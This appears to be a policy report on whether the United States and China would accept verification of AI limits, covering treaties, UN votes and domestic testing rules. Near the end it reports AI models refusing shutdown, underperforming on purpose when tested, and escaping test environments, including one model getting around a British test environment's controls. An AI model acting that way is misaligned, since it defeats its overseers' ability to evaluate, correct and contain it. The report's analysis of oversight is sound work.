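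China and Russia submitted a draft treaty in 2008, and revised it in 2014, that would ban weapons in orbit but leave verification to a possible later protocol. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance. China is evidently willing to propose a binding limit before settling how to verify it, which would be a poor basis for a compute cap that a country could break within a month.

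### Unequal inspection

China has received 701 chemical inspections and does not object to inspection as such. Its stated objection is to discrimination. In the white paper, China opposes double standards, exceptionalism and rules written by "certain country blocs", and prefers treaties that are open to all and negotiated through the UN. A bilateral AI agreement would not meet that preference, but China has accepted bilateral terms before, in the audit agreement.

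China's idea of equality depends on the type of weapon. It has accepted the same rules for everyone on chemical weapons, but does not consider identical obligations enough on nuclear weapons, because countries start with very different arsenals. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts first, and says all nuclear powers should join negotiations only "when conditions are ripe".

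Chinese officials seem to view AI more the way they view nuclear weapons. The white paper groups AI with space and cyberspace as "a new focus of strategic security". If that view prevails, Beijing could ask the United States to disclose or limit its compute first, because the United States has far more.

A possible, less principled explanation for the same record is that China accepts inspectors where they threaten little of strategic value and refuses them where it needs secrecy. A small nuclear force survives partly because an enemy cannot be sure where all of it is. China could refuse inspections of frontier data centres for a similar reason, if only to hide how many chips it has. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether fairness or secrecy was the motive, since both lead China to refuse when it is the weaker side. An American offer to open its own data centres on identical terms would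 be a good test, because it would remove the complaint about discrimination and leave secrecy as the only reason to refuse.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also urged Washington to keep its chip restrictions. Two days later Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development.

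In English, this sounds as if Guo was dismissing warnings about AI. Global Times, in *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, instead translates the phrase as "spreading threat narratives" and reports that the questioner mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. Guo may therefore have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat. In either translation, he did not say whether China would slow down, and his reported answer does not mention verification.

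The second apparent reply, an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was probably not a reply at all. China Cyberspace, the magazine of China's internet regulator, posted it on 13 September. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention the American calls and finds no sign that the timing was coordinated. The essay appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, according to 經濟通's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), so Chen may well have written it earlier. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet summarising the Washington Post, reports that he tied the slowdown initiative directly to US export controls. But the passage it quotes is about access to technology and does not mention a slowdown, so Bloomberg's account is more convincing.

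Chen lists six risks, from political rumours to AI-guided warfare. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not accuse anyone of using the models against China.

His warning about espionage is the most relevant to inspection. He writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, and that careless Chinese users send sensitive data abroad through foreign AI products. A security minister with these worries would probably see a foreign inspector with access to training logs as another way for secrets to leave the country. China might ask for the kind of managed access that other treaties allow, but the essay as reported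 does not discuss this.

Chen's remedies are mostly domestic. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a platform for supervising AI security, stronger security reviews, new laws, and research into chips and software. Internationally, he calls for "a fair and open international AI rules system" and opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". Chen is a senior official writing under his own name, so the essay is good evidence of how the security ministry sees AI, but it is not an offer to another government.

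Xi's own statements on human control are broader. The initiative he announced in 2023 calls for AI always to remain under human control. In June 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, repeated his instruction to study and prevent AI's potential risks and to protect the people's interests and national security. At the Shanghai conference in July, he asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. People's Daily quoted these questions again in November.

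Xi has also told officials to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI (quoted by Chen and translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Here the concern is China's control over its own technology and a strong position in writing the rules. This is compatible with human control over machines, but it could conflict with outside scrutiny, since inspectors would give other countries some influence over how China showed its compliance.

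The military wording is more specific. Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was responding to a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The 2025 white paper has a similar rule and adds that humans must bear ultimate responsibility. None of these statements explains how one country would prove to another that a person was in control. A government can satisfy them through its own chain of command, and other countries would have to trust that it had done so.

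### The containment argument and the American reply

Beijing's case against outside limits is that they serve to hold China back when combined with chip controls. Officials have made parts of this argument. In April 2026, Guo rejected American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In June, his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and called for a non-discriminatory environment (China Daily, 2026). Chen complains about countries that use "national security" to justify technology controls and entity lists, which restrict sales to named foreign firms. He does not name the United States, but Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* interprets this as criticism of it.

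China's Ministry of Commerce made the strongest statement. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning they trained their own models on the American models' outputs. The ministry replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). According to ABC News in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

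Unofficial sources make the complete argument. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies", according to the Associated Press in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The account was demanding reciprocity in rules for companies rather than in inspection.

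Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, was more encouraging. He told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Cui no longer speaks for the government either, and dialogue falls far short of inspection.

Whether the containment argument is right depends on what an agreement would limit. If each country had to freeze its stock of chips, China would keep roughly 6% of the world total, by Epoch AI's count, and the American lead would become permanent. If an agreement instead capped the size of a single training run, both countries could reach the cap, since China has many times the 10,000 or so chips that a run of 10^25 operations would need. The United States would lose its advantage in the largest runs, though it could still carry out more runs and serve more users.

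Verifying a cap could hurt China even if the cap itself favoured it. If China declared all its chips, American officials would learn how well their export controls were working, including how many chips had been smuggled in. They could then use the list to close gaps in the controls. This gives Beijing a practical reason to refuse declarations for as long as the controls remain, apart from any principle about sovereignty. The two sides could agree not to use declared data for export enforcement, but China would have to trust the United States to keep that agreement.

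Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raises the same difficulty in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute, she asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

American officials reply that the controls protect national security. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described them as tailored measures on a narrow set of technologies and denied that they were a technology blockade. The September advisory gives another reason, that Chinese companies take capabilities they did not develop. Trump emphasizes winning more. He has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". That makes it harder for Chinese officials to believe Sullivan's narrower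 justification.

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, also blamed China for the lack of an agreement. He said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that the United States could not verify any promise China made. Guo's published answer does not reject a slowdown. Sacks may have known of a private exchange, or taken the remark about fear-mongering as a refusal.

### Official texts on inspecting AI

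None of these official Chinese statements mentions foreign inspection of AI data centres, models or staff, and neither do the published extracts of Chen's essay. The white paper comes closest, discussing inspectors in chemical plants, monitoring stations for nuclear tests and a verification protocol for biological weapons. For military AI, it calls for "a quality control system and risk response mechanism" but does not mention verification.

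China does not address inspection of AI in these statements, which places it at "silence", the lowest level of the scale. A less prominent document may still contain a position. Chinese officials know the vocabulary of verification well, so they may have deliberately left it out of the AI passage, but that is a guess.

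## International bodies and multilateral texts: what each government signed or refused

China has not said officially whether it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. The international texts that each government has joined or refused are further evidence of its position, because signing or voting puts that position on record with other governments. Between November 2023 and July 2024, the United States and China backed the same three texts on AI. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the United States turned against most such efforts, while China continued to support those at the United Nations. Unless the texts provided for outside scrutiny, this record is little evidence that China is more willing than the United States to accept it.

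### The Bletchley Declaration (November 2023)

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

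Much of what the signatories agreed about evaluation is addressed to companies. They said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing their systems. They also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about plans to measure and monitor harmful capabilities, a phrase that lets developers decide how much to reveal.

Governments committed to less. They promised to build "respective risk-based policies", with evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. They agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They also supported an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. None of these commitments required a government to tell another government how any of its models had performed.

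On the second day, a smaller group supported working together on tests of the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, lists the group's members as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The list includes the United States but not China, although both governments endorsed testing in general.

### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

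The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was one of the resolution's 123 co-sponsors. The American representative told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

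*UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, is more detailed on testing than the Bletchley Declaration. In paragraph 6, the General Assembly encourages "internationally interoperable" evaluation and testing before AI systems are deployed. Evaluators in different countries could then compare their results. It also encourages ways for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. However, the reports are meant to help fix the system, and no government has to share them with another.

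Paragraph 6 also begins with the qualification that states are to act "where appropriate", in line with their own priorities and through their own regulations. A later clause encourages those who build and use AI to share information, but only "on mutually agreed terms".

China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. The resolution is mostly about helping developing countries through training, finance and technology transfer. Testing appears once, in a list of the stages in an AI system's life.

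The resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The same day, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster such an environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu ran the foreign ministry's arms control department from 2018 to 2022, so he would have known how to draft a verification clause if Beijing had wanted one.

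None of the three texts lets one state check another. They are not binding, create no body to receive reports, and leave testing to each country under its own laws. Both resolutions also exclude military AI, as does WAICO's restriction to civilian systems.

### The Biden administration's network of safety institutes

The Biden administration accepted closer scrutiny from its allies. After the Bletchley summit, the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute, a government office that tests advanced models. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In the network's first joint exercise, several members tested one of Meta's openly available models to see how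 well their results agreed.

British officials also tested American models before their release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. This counts as outside testing on the scale in the first section, but the companies gave access voluntarily and the foreign testers came from a close ally. The tests show that such testing is practical, but not that Washington would have let Chinese officials do the same.

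### The Paris statement and the AI Action Plan (2025)

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States, three weeks into the Trump administration, broke with the earlier summits and did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain also did not sign, but objected instead that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

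The Paris statement focused more on access, sustainability and work than on dangerous models. It noted the voluntary safety commitments from earlier summits and referred to plans for a scientific panel and a dialogue at the UN. It did not require any testing, so neither China's signature nor the United States' refusal changed how much scrutiny either country faced.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The section lists the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union among the bodies that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies. The White House complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

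The plan directed the State and Commerce departments to use the United States' position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. This treats the bodies as places to compete with China over standards. Both countries would need to trust the findings of an international verification body, which is difficult if each believes the staff are under the other's influence. The plan also proposed confirming where advanced chips are, a check aimed at other countries.

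### The UN panel and dialogue

In September 2024, under the Biden administration, the United States and other UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Members negotiated the details in a resolution in New York through the first half of 2025. A draft of 24 June added a clause limiting the resolution to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the final version without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the Trump administration did not call for one at that stage.

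Both bodies have little power. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes one main report a year, which summarises "existing research" and must not prescribe policy. It has no right to demand test results from companies or make site visits.

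The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. Its seven listed topics include safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The UN scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

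The United States had hardened its position by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. It asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia. The American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper.

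A panel that summarises published research does not take authority from anyone, so the American worry makes more sense if it is about what such bodies might become. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, and these will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. A government that wants no global rules at all has some reason to object early. But agreed priorities are a long way from rules, and even rules would not amount to verification without inspectors.

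### Military AI

The United States and China have both moved away from endorsing international statements on military AI. The main series of statements comes from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The table covers the summit documents and three General Assembly votes of 1 December 2025.

| Text | United States | China |
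|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain, 2025 (167 to 5) | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 (118 to 9) | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, 2025 (164 to 6) | Against | Abstained |
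| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which does not list the states that abstained on the nuclear text. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so by that account it abstained.

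The Biden administration also launched its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states joined it, but China did not. Each state that joins agrees to test its own military AI rigorously and to keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but it does not have to show anyone the test results.

The American position changed most clearly on the general military resolution. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024 and against this one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The 2025 resolution mainly arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, but the United States objected to a possible later regime rather than to the meeting. In its *Explanation of vote*, it said that the resolution "risks starting down" a path towards global control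 over AI and over American forces, and that deciding AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

The UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States voted against the text, but this is weaker evidence about Trump's policy because Britain, France and Russia did too. China abstained, which does not mean that it rejects human control, since Xi had affirmed the principle with Biden in November 2024. Nuclear-armed states may simply dislike the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

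At A Coruña in February 2026, about a third of the 85 states attending initially endorsed the final document, and the United States and China opted out. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsing states. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tensions between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign. China's reasons are less clear.

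Endorsing the document would not have exposed either country to inspection. According to RSIS, an international commission had recommended a permanent dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, but the document included none of them. The dialogue and the network would have created at most a place to talk. The nuclear agreement would have been very difficult to verify without access to command systems, which no nuclear power shows to its rivals.

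### American statements against global governance

At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that he also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". The administration's doubts about existential risk gave it less reason to open US companies to checks against that risk.

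Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. Kratsios's quoted words do not imply this, since a duty to notify other countries of an accident need not involve centralized control.

Kratsios used broader wording in New Delhi five months later: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. This argument resembles China's doctrine of cyber-sovereignty, though Kratsios was defending light regulation and the Chinese doctrine also covers strict state control.

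Trump repeated the objection in China, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, "almost completely good" but said that the bad elements needed careful management. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything to "control and stifle" the technology. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* has "control or stifle", which would rule out more because it covers controls that do not stifle. He was speaking loosely, so neither version should carry much weight as a statement on verification.

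These objections concern international bodies and global rules, and do not rule out an agreement between two governments. In explaining its vote on military AI, the United States welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". By the time Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Washington had also agreed to hold talks on AI with Beijing. Four days before he spoke, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. So the Trump administration does sign multilateral texts on AI, but it prefers to choose the other signatories.

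A bilateral agreement that capped training runs would still be hard to reconcile with Trump's broader language, because its purpose would be to control the technology. He would have to present it as something other than regulation, perhaps arms control.

### The proposal to verify the Biological Weapons Convention with AI

The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Trump seemed to offer the opposite. He told the General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

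Trump did not explain how the system would work. It might search scientific papers, purchase records, disease reports and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme, since human analysts could not review so much material. The United States had rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, so the offer was a notable change of tone.

Trump's proposal was to use AI to check biological laboratories, not to verify AI itself. The United States could run such a system on foreign data without letting anyone into an American data centre. If the system used only public records and intelligence, it would be close to national technical means. If it used data from inside laboratories, governments would have to agree to supply that data, but they would be disclosing biological work, not chips or training runs.

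Both kinds of verification raise the question of trust. Other countries would need to know that an American model had not been built to overlook American laboratories or to accuse Chinese ones. They would probably ask to test it, see its training data, and confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. Engineers face similar problems in verifying an agreement on AI. But here the owner would be showing one model that it wanted others to trust, and testing that model would not reveal how many chips the United States had or what else its companies were training.

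A month later, American diplomats predicted in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". They also called efforts to control AI through the UN counterproductive and urged all members to hold violators of existing treaties accountable. The administration evidently accepts the principle of verification for weapons, but it has not applied that principle to AI in these statements.

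### Does China's support for the UN amount to support for verification?

China has consistently backed a central role for the UN in AI governance. Fu called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" in 2024, and China has supported the panel and the Dialogue. This arguably matters for verification because a UN system could apply the same rules to every member, which would answer China's objection to unequal inspection. Chinese officials would also find it harder to dismiss a proposal from an institution they had praised for years.

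But China has so far supported UN bodies that cannot check anything. After the vote on the panel, its representative asked the experts to treat capacity building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations, whose summary of his remarks does not mention testing or compliance. When the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Its delegate stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, and called capacity building a core priority, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Many members need these things, but a country can support them without opening any of its own facilities to inspection.

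China has also been more cautious when a text comes closer to restricting weapons. It did not oppose a resolution that arranged informal exchanges on military AI, but it abstained on one about autonomous weapons, which called for work towards an instrument that states might later negotiate. These are few votes, and governments abstain for many reasons, but the pattern fits a government that values the UN as a forum and wants to keep its military options open.

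China also has a diplomatic motive, since voting with 116 other countries against the United States and Paraguay improves its standing with developing countries and requires almost nothing of it. A vote on a more demanding proposal would be more informative. The Assembly could, for example, ask states to declare their largest data centres, or ask the panel to assess verification methods. A Chinese vote for declarations would be good evidence that China is willing to accept scrutiny, and a vote for the study would be weaker but still useful evidence. None of the AI resolutions described here contains either request.

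China's support for the UN therefore mainly shows that it would like to negotiate there. The United States has shown that it would not, so the two governments would first have to agree on a forum if they ever wanted a verified agreement. A bilateral deal seems likelier, since Washington has ruled out UN control of AI and Beijing has accepted bilateral inspection before, for company audits.

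## What each government can already inspect at home

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each government would first have to find out what its own companies were training, on which chips and in which data centres. Without that knowledge, it could not declare those training runs to the other government, and it could break the agreement without noticing even if it had signed in good faith.

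China has binding rules, but most of them apply only once a company offers an AI service to the public. The United States required companies to report on AI training for almost 15 months, but since January 2025 it has relied on what they volunteer. Neither kind of access has a level on the scale in the first section, which covers only what foreigners would learn.

### China's Interim Measures

The main binding rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies issued together and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.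 This exemption is the biggest gap for a cap on training, because a forbidden run would be over before any product launch and the developer might never launch the model.

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These services probably include any chatbot open to everyone. The final version covers fewer services than an April 2023 draft, which would have required every public provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration for an assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Rules on online platforms from 2018 let a company assess itself or hire an assessor and then submit the report, so the regulator often starts from the company's own account.

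A national standard sets out what the company should test. An earlier version, from February 2024, lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates socialist values. Under that version, companies should ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter parts of the final standard are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Passing every test would mainly show that a company's chatbot avoids forbidden content, and would not show how much compute went into the model.

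Article 19 gives regulators more. During an inspection the provider must explain where its training data came from, what types of data it used, how its staff labelled them and how the algorithms work. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. The Chinese text lists the scale of the training data too, though the usual English translation has "models" at that point. Scale matters because a regulator who knows it can estimate the compute behind a model with a common rule of thumb:

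C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the weights in the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the cap in the imagined agreement. The estimate leaves out failed runs and some later stages of training, and it depends on honest figures from the company. Article 19 does not mention chips or data centres, so a regulator could not easily check those figures against hardware.

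A provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem can lose the right to offer its service. That threatens a company with millions of users far more than a laboratory with none. The rules are also harder to apply to open-weight models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public.

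The Chinese government can also learn about a company through the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and through the state-owned firms that run many of the country's data centres. Beijing could probably discover what any one developer was training, but a declaration under an international agreement would need a routine record of every large site and training run.

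### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes a second document, a framework that covers training more directly but has no legal force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It wrote the framework to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and has issued a new version every September since 2024.

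TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) dealt mainly with flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee also warned in the framework that it could not rule out AI one day obtaining outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The committee now said that a sudden leap in machine intelligence could lead to loss of control, and made preventing this one of its governing principles.

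The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Some dangers that earlier versions described as future risks now appear as reported events. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. This matters for any agreement that relies on testing, because a model that hides its abilities from a company's own engineers could also hide them from foreign testers.

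Version 3.0 also names the dimensions for grading risk that the international texts left open: the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. That passage does not list training compute, so another government could not tell from a Chinese risk grade whether a training run had exceeded a limit.

The committee also complains that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Zhao says the framework gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to follow training. It asks developers to validate safety themselves during training. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, citing Reuters, reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated. China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments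 and outside testing.

The guidance may still affect what companies do. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators can measure companies against it even though it is not mandatory (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Parts of it could also become law. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, and the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo said in August that work on broader AI legislation was speeding up. Either the standard or the legislation could impose binding rules on training, though neither has yet.

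### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. The department also had to require anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

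The order set interim thresholds until the department could write its own. The duty on models began at 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The duty on clusters applied to those in a single data centre with fast internal connections, starting at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second.

These reports covered much the same information as the declarations described in the first section, but the thresholds were too high for the imagined agreement. At the H100's peak speed, a cluster would have needed about 100,000 chips to be reportable. A company with 10,000 chips could have broken the imagined cap without having to report either the run or the cluster to the government.

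The duty was binding because the order invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the Act bars the government from disclosing the company's report unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Sharing a report with Beijing would presumably have required such a decision or a new law.

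In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also have covered companies' plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A later president could restore the reporting duty by order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act's main powers. Other countries would have to allow for the possibility that a successor could cancel it just as quickly.

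### Testing by agreement

The Trump administration at first seemed likely to give up testing too, but it kept the government's testing office under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release.

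The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, added a second channel for models with dangerous hacking abilities. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the change of policy to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The channel works in three steps:

- Security agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models.
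- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.

An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit. Mondaq suggests that companies may still feel obliged to take part, since refusing could harm their reputation and draw national security scrutiny.

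The order gives the NSA the final say over the standard and the job of applying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. The problem is worse for a foreign government, which could not tell whether the American list of covered models was complete because it would not know the criteria for inclusion.

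The details of the channel are secret as well. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August to settle how it would work (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration does not plan to publish the resulting framework, which covers closed models before release and leaves released open models unrestricted. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British officials helped to test American models in 2024, so if the framework does prevent this, the United States has moved away from outside testing, at least for the models it covers.

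American and British officials have tested open-weight Chinese models. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test environment. Chinese officials have no comparable way to study a closed American model before its release.

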